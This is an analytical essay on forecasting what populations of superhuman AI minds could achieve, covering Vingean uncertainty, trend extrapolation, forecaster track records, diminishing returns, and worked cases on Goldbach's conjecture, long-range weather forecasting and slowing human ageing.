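In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky answers Vinge by arguing that we can often predict what a better mind will achieve without knowing how. A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster would guess the same move for either of them in any given position, because the weak player can only look for the best move. But the weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but can be confident that they will get there.

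*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates the probability of every move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but very different forecasts of the game's result.

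For example, suppose the observer always gives an 80% chance to the move that looks best. If Deep Blue plays a different move, that move probably has a strength the observer missed, whereas a different move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. RandomBlue would play the best-looking move throughout a 40-move game only about once in 7,500 games. To expect Deep Blue to win, the observer has to know that its moves serve a purpose, and the probabilities for single moves don't include that information.

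This kind of prediction requires a known goal. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't predict where the car will stop, however good the driver is. It also requires evidence of ability. In the LessWrong discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, one commenter points out that we expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten ordinary masters before. The commenter compares him to a thermostat, because we can predict that the room will be at 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on.

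The goal also has to be reachable. In a hard enough frost, the heating can't keep the room at 20°C, even if the thermostat works perfectly. In chess this is rarely in doubt, because the better player only has to beat the other one. But a disease may have no treatment that works, or none that could work by a given date. If someone asked a million AI minds to cure Alzheimer's disease, we would know their goal and might know their record on easier problems, but we couldn't tell from either whether a cure was reachable.

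We can sometimes recognise a mind's ability without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders were very capable, because the cables carry electricity efficiently whatever the machine is for. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, people already know the best moves, so a more capable mind could not surprise us with better ones.

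### Wolpert on things we cannot imagine

We can predict only outcomes that we can describe. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2022) asks about things that people could never conceive of. He works through 12 questions, starting with why evolution produced intelligence. He considers language perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have invented, but severely limited. Since people formulate mathematics in language, he asks whether mathematics is limited too.

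One reason he is suspicious is that all human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols. Perhaps reality happens to suit such strings, or perhaps we notice only the parts that do, just as a single-celled paramecium can't notice that it is unable to ask questions.

Finite phrases can describe some infinite things. For example, "the circumference of a circle divided by its diameter" determines every digit of pi. But there are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so language can't describe almost all of them. It's hard to name a practical problem that depends on one of these missing numbers, though, because a measurement gives only a few digits.

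If finite strings were the obstacle, a civilisation of AI minds would be no better off than people, because digital computers also store everything as finite strings. A better mind would have an advantage only if the obstacle were more specifically human, such as how much a person can keep in mind at once. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) looks for natural limits of this narrower kind by estimating both human intellectual capacities and the complexity of what mathematicians study. Such limits are easier to test, because researchers can measure the length of a proof and how much of it a person can follow.

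Wolpert acknowledges that he can't give a definite yes or no to most of his questions. He gives reasons to take unimaginable ideas seriously, but he doesn't show that any exist, or that a more capable mind would have them. His essay is therefore a good argument against any claim to have listed everything a superior mind might do, but it doesn't support any particular item on such a list.

### Setting a minimum and a maximum

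People can usefully judge what a population of AI minds could do by finding a level it could surely reach and a level it could not exceed. To find the minimum, we can ask what many able people would achieve with more time, which requires no assumption about unfamiliar kinds of thinking. For example, about 100 mathematicians spent roughly half a century classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in a proof of more than 10,000 pages. Human-equivalent minds could by definition do the same work, and they would presumably finish sooner because they could run faster and without breaks.

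The usual error is to calculate the person-years a result requires and assume that it arrives as soon as the population has worked that long. This ignores that some work is hard to divide among many workers and that experiments take time. Another error is to treat the minimum a population could achieve as the best estimate, since a population that could certainly repeat a past achievement may be able to do far more.

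We can use theorems and physical laws to judge the maximum, because they apply even to minds we know nothing about. If physicists are right about energy, no intelligence can build a machine that creates energy from nothing. Wolpert proved a limit of this kind, reported in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*. For example, if two computers each have to predict what the other will display, and the second is built to display the opposite of whatever the first predicts, at least one prediction must fail, even if both computers reason perfectly.

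Like Turing's result about whether programs stop, this result rules out only a general ability. People go wrong when they take it to mean that no mind could know a particular fact. The physical limits described earlier are also so far above present computers that they rarely matter to a practical question.

### Existence proofs from nature

Anything that already exists is physically possible, so a single example can refute a claim that something is impossible. Long before aeroplanes, birds showed that an object heavier than air could fly, and the human brain shows that 20 watts is enough power for human intelligence.

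An example in nature can show that something is possible, but not when or how people will manage it. People watched birds throughout history but built no powered aeroplane until 1903, and that aeroplane didn't flap its wings. Things that nature lacks can also be possible. Evolution works by small changes to living bodies and never produced a jet engine or a radio telescope, but people have built both.

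### Extending a trend

People can forecast by extending measured trends, even if they don't understand the next invention. This works well if the causes of past improvement continue, but the forecast can depend heavily on which years are used. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its January 2026 table, this was 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March cut recent figures by up to 20%. The length doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

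| Doubling time used | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | About six working weeks |
| 89 days | 92 hours | About 13 working years |

Both rows start from the same measurement, but they differ by a factor of about five after one year and about a hundred after three. METR considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours, so it will need new ones even to check the one-year forecasts.

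Computing power may also be a less useful measure than it seems. Genewein and colleagues consider it much easier to forecast than what it will make possible. Ten more years of recent trends would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but the researchers can't say whether ability would then grow steadily or exponentially. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing power to performance, have predicted results well over a limited range, but simple ones sometimes break down. Genewein and colleagues also warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty grows so fast that the median forecast may be little use.

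### Choosing a precedent

Another kind of forecast compares AI with earlier technologies. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala, the economist Robin Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry about 67 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and 12 weeks.

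This method keeps forecasters from relying on an appealing story about how the new technology works. Hanson used it to argue against Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI might rapidly overtake everyone else, since earlier growth was spread across whole economies. Yudkowsky replied that a surface resemblance is a poor guide if the causes differ, and that farming and factories never redesigned the human brain.

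There are only two such changes to learn from, and a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing a different precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor use electric motors, which suggest decades of gradual adoption. Precedents are more useful for finding what is missing from a forecast, such as the time it takes to rebuild factories, than for judging whether change will take weeks or decades.

### How well forecasters have done

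Past forecasts can show how far to trust these methods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in each subject, about AI, climate change and other risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that have since been settled. Four concerned AI performance on contest mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), understanding long passages (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

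| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models affected all four forecasts, so the mistakes are not independent. But both groups clearly expected slower progress. Forecasters had made a similar error in a 2021 contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. They predicted that the best score on MATH by June 2022 would be 12.7%, and it was 50.3%.

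Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected climate technology to advance much faster than it did. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Progress on the AI tests needed only software and chips, while meeting the climate forecasts required people to build expensive plants. The results are consistent with physical bottlenecks slowing progress, though the sample is small.

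Forecasters have also often expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1965, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines could do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Even Steinhardt's forecasters were slightly too optimistic on one test, which measured how well image recognition resists deliberate tampering. They expected 70.4%, and the best system reached 66.6%.

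Simon and Hinton extrapolated from success at some tasks to a whole occupation or to all work, while most of the forecasts that proved too slow concerned a fixed test. Claims about what an AI civilisation could do are usually much closer to Simon's and Hinton's predictions. The record is therefore a reason to expect faster progress than forecast on measurable problems, but it does not justify the same optimism about every claim.

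Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the researchers were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 69 years later, in 2116, although the two descriptions seem to mean nearly the same thing.

We also can't simply listen to whoever was right last time. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the short term, and individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but even that didn't clearly beat the rule. Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

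More recent panels still expect human-level AI to be decades away. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. However, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported recent test results that suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

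Almost all these forecasts are about when machines will reach a level that people have already defined. No one has a comparable record of predicting what minds more capable than the best humans will achieve. Insiders have struggled to make accurate predictions even over short periods, as Anthropic's mistaken forecast about the Riemann hypothesis showed.

### What would "1,000 times smarter" mean?

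People often describe superior minds by a multiple, which can mean very different things. A thousand copies of a mind do a thousand times as much thinking but may make progress only 32 times as fast. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can finish three years of thought in about a day. A thousand times as much computing power may improve a test score by only a few points.

Multiplying an IQ score makes no sense, because IQ tests rank people against one another, with the average set at 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A thousand times the average would be an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the average. There is no such person to compare with, and no test could produce such a score. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is a similar mistake, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

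Vinge imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities "in every way", who could meet all the owner's wishes and still have 99.9% of its time free. The 99.9% figure follows only if the thousandfold advantage is in speed. If the slave could also think of things its owner never would, the share of its time left free would not measure that advantage.

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better at some things and worse at others, because an engineer can't optimise everything at once.

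One mind can be better than another at every task someone cares about, even though Kelly is right that no single number can rank all minds. A modern laptop beats one from 1995 on speed, memory, weight and battery life, though nobody has combined these into a correct measure of quality. Kelly's argument about trade-offs is weaker for a population of AI minds than for one mind, because a population can include specialists and give each task to the right one.

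Kelly also asks why human intelligence can't already be the maximum, since every other physical quantity seems to be finite. But a maximum can exist and still be far above human level, as it does in chess.

His most useful criticism is of what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. This goes too far, because better thinking can find new answers in old data. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity. But many physicists were convinced only after a new observation in 1919, when astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun.

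### Thorstad's diminishing returns

Thorstad makes a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the prediction that self-improving AI will soon leave people far behind. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given. Besides the growing difficulty of finding ideas, he cites bottlenecks and limited resources. He also notes that performance tends to grow more slowly than the resources put in. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains.

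Genewein and colleagues, who cite him, agree that sustained runaway growth is a strong assumption. Growth in natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing well before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows where AI research would start to slow.

A steady gain on one scale can be enormous on another, which weakens his last argument. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computing power, add only 600 rating points. But under the rating formula, that gain multiplies the program's ratio of game points won to game points lost by about 32. Against a fixed opponent, then, the ratio grows roughly as the square root of computing power, so the returns diminish but are far from negligible.

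Thorstad's argument remains strong against anyone who expects intelligence to explode simply because each improvement makes the next one possible. It is less relevant to the claim about human-equivalent minds, which doesn't require self-improvement. Even slow returns can add up to abilities far above ours if the investment is large enough.

### Two opposite mistakes

A mind's superior intelligence is not enough reason to think it could do anything someone can name. People who assume it could usually argue that a more intelligent mind would find a way to do what humans can't see how to do, but the same argument would imply that a perpetual motion machine is possible. Genewein and colleagues reject this reasoning when they say that ASI would not be omnipotent. They say it might or might not be able to cure ageing, rearrange matter at will with tiny robots, upload human brains or build structures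 that capture a star's energy.

Each of these powers needs its own evidence. A star-sized power station might be possible even if brain uploading is not, and a mind that could do both might still take centuries to do so. An argument that applies equally well to every power on the list is probably not based on the details of any of them.

The opposite mistake is to treat whatever we can't imagine as impossible. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. He knew of no way to study a substance without a sample. About 25 years later, Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff discovered that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, and astronomers began to identify the elements in the Sun and stars.

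Comte was right that nobody could bring back a piece of a star, but he wrongly assumed that this ruled out every way of learning what stars are made of. A claim that something is impossible is much stronger if it follows from a law that applies to all methods, as with perpetual motion, than if it follows from the failure of the methods people have thought of.

### A theorem that has been open for centuries

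People can use these methods to judge the claim that a large population of human-equivalent minds could prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, within ten years.

First, no known law rules out a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but a proof may not exist. The conjecture could be false, although computers have found no counterexample among even numbers up to 4 × 10^18. It could also be true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms, as Gödel showed some statements are.

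Human mathematicians have solved some very old problems, which sets an encouraging minimum for what human-level AI minds could do. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after it was stated. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture. A population of AI minds could explore many more approaches and check its proofs in Lean. But nobody knows whether proving the full conjecture needs a lot of work or an idea that none of the minds would have.

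Recent trends are also favourable. Besides the results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantages of quantum computers. But these are successes that people chose to announce, and they don't show how many attempts failed. A few successes also don't guarantee that many more will soon follow. In 1996, a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but for decades afterwards programs did not solve other famous problems in large numbers.

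It is easier to predict that some open problem will be solved than that a particular one will. If 20 famous problems each have an independent 10% chance of being solved within ten years, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be. Someone can therefore be confident that such a population would settle some long-open problems, as AI systems seem to have done already, and still have little idea whether it would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

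### The weather in two months

Someone might claim that AI minds could predict whether it will rain in London on a particular date 60 days away. The maximum is much more informative here than in mathematics, because chaos seems to limit detailed forecasts to about two weeks. That estimate could be somewhat wrong, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about four for the claim to be true.

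Past progress gives no reason to expect useful weather forecasts 60 days ahead. Meteorologists have extended the useful range by about one day each decade. At that rate, going from ten days to 60 would take 500 years, even if chaos set no limit.

Some parts of the climate, such as the warm Pacific waters of El Niño, change slowly enough that scientists can already predict them months ahead. These predictions help forecasters estimate how likely rain is, but don't show which days will be wet. Suppose that it rains on 40% of days on average, but on 50% in some years and 30% in an equal number of others. A forecaster who knows only the average gets a Brier score of 0.24. One who always knows which kind of year is coming does slightly better, with 0.23.

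So a very capable population would probably improve seasonal forecasts a little and still fail at the daily forecast. The claim that it might control the weather instead is a different one, and would need evidence that anyone could steer a storm. We can be more confident about this example than the other two, because the limit applies to any method of forecasting from imperfect measurements.

### Slowing human ageing

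People can't judge a claim about "greatly slowing ageing" until the phrase is defined. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If a treatment halved the speed of ageing from the age of 30, the risk would double every 16 years, and an 80-year-old would have the same risk as a 55-year-old today, about a ninth of what is usual at 80.

No known physical law forbids this. Living bodies take in energy and repair themselves, so they don't have to wear out at a fixed rate. Other mammals also show that long life is possible. Bowhead whales can live more than 200 years. Naked mole-rats, which are about the size of mice, can live nearly 40 years, roughly ten times as long as mice. But these animals evolved their long lives over millions of years, and every cell in their bodies carries the necessary genes from the start, so they don't show that a drug could do the same for an adult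 human.

Laboratory results set a modest minimum for what more capable minds could do. In a 2009 study, the drug rapamycin extended the lives of male mice by 9% and of female mice by 14%, even though treatment began when they were already old. A larger population of researchers would very likely find better treatments for mice. But mice live only about three years, and many treatments that work in mice fail in people.

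The most obvious trend, rising life expectancy, is a misleading guide to how far AI could extend human life. Since 1840, the highest national life expectancy has risen by about two and a half years per decade. Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and suggests that AI could help double it again, to 150. He acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, so they are weak evidence about ageing itself. The record for the longest human life has not changed since Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997.

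If a treatment halved the speed of ageing, a trial could show its effect well within a decade. Suppose that doctors give it to 10,000 people aged 70 with an annual risk of death of 2%, and compare them with 10,000 untreated people. If it works immediately, about 1,060 of the treated group will die within five years, compared with about 1,180 of the others. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. Doctors would need much longer to learn whether the benefit lasted or whether the treatment caused other harm.

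Such a treatment looks possible in principle, and a large population of AI minds would have a better chance of finding one than today's researchers do. But the examples suggesting this come from other species, and the human trend measures something else, so neither gives a sound basis for predicting a date. No one knows enough about human biology to be confident that AI would achieve this in ten years, or that it never could.
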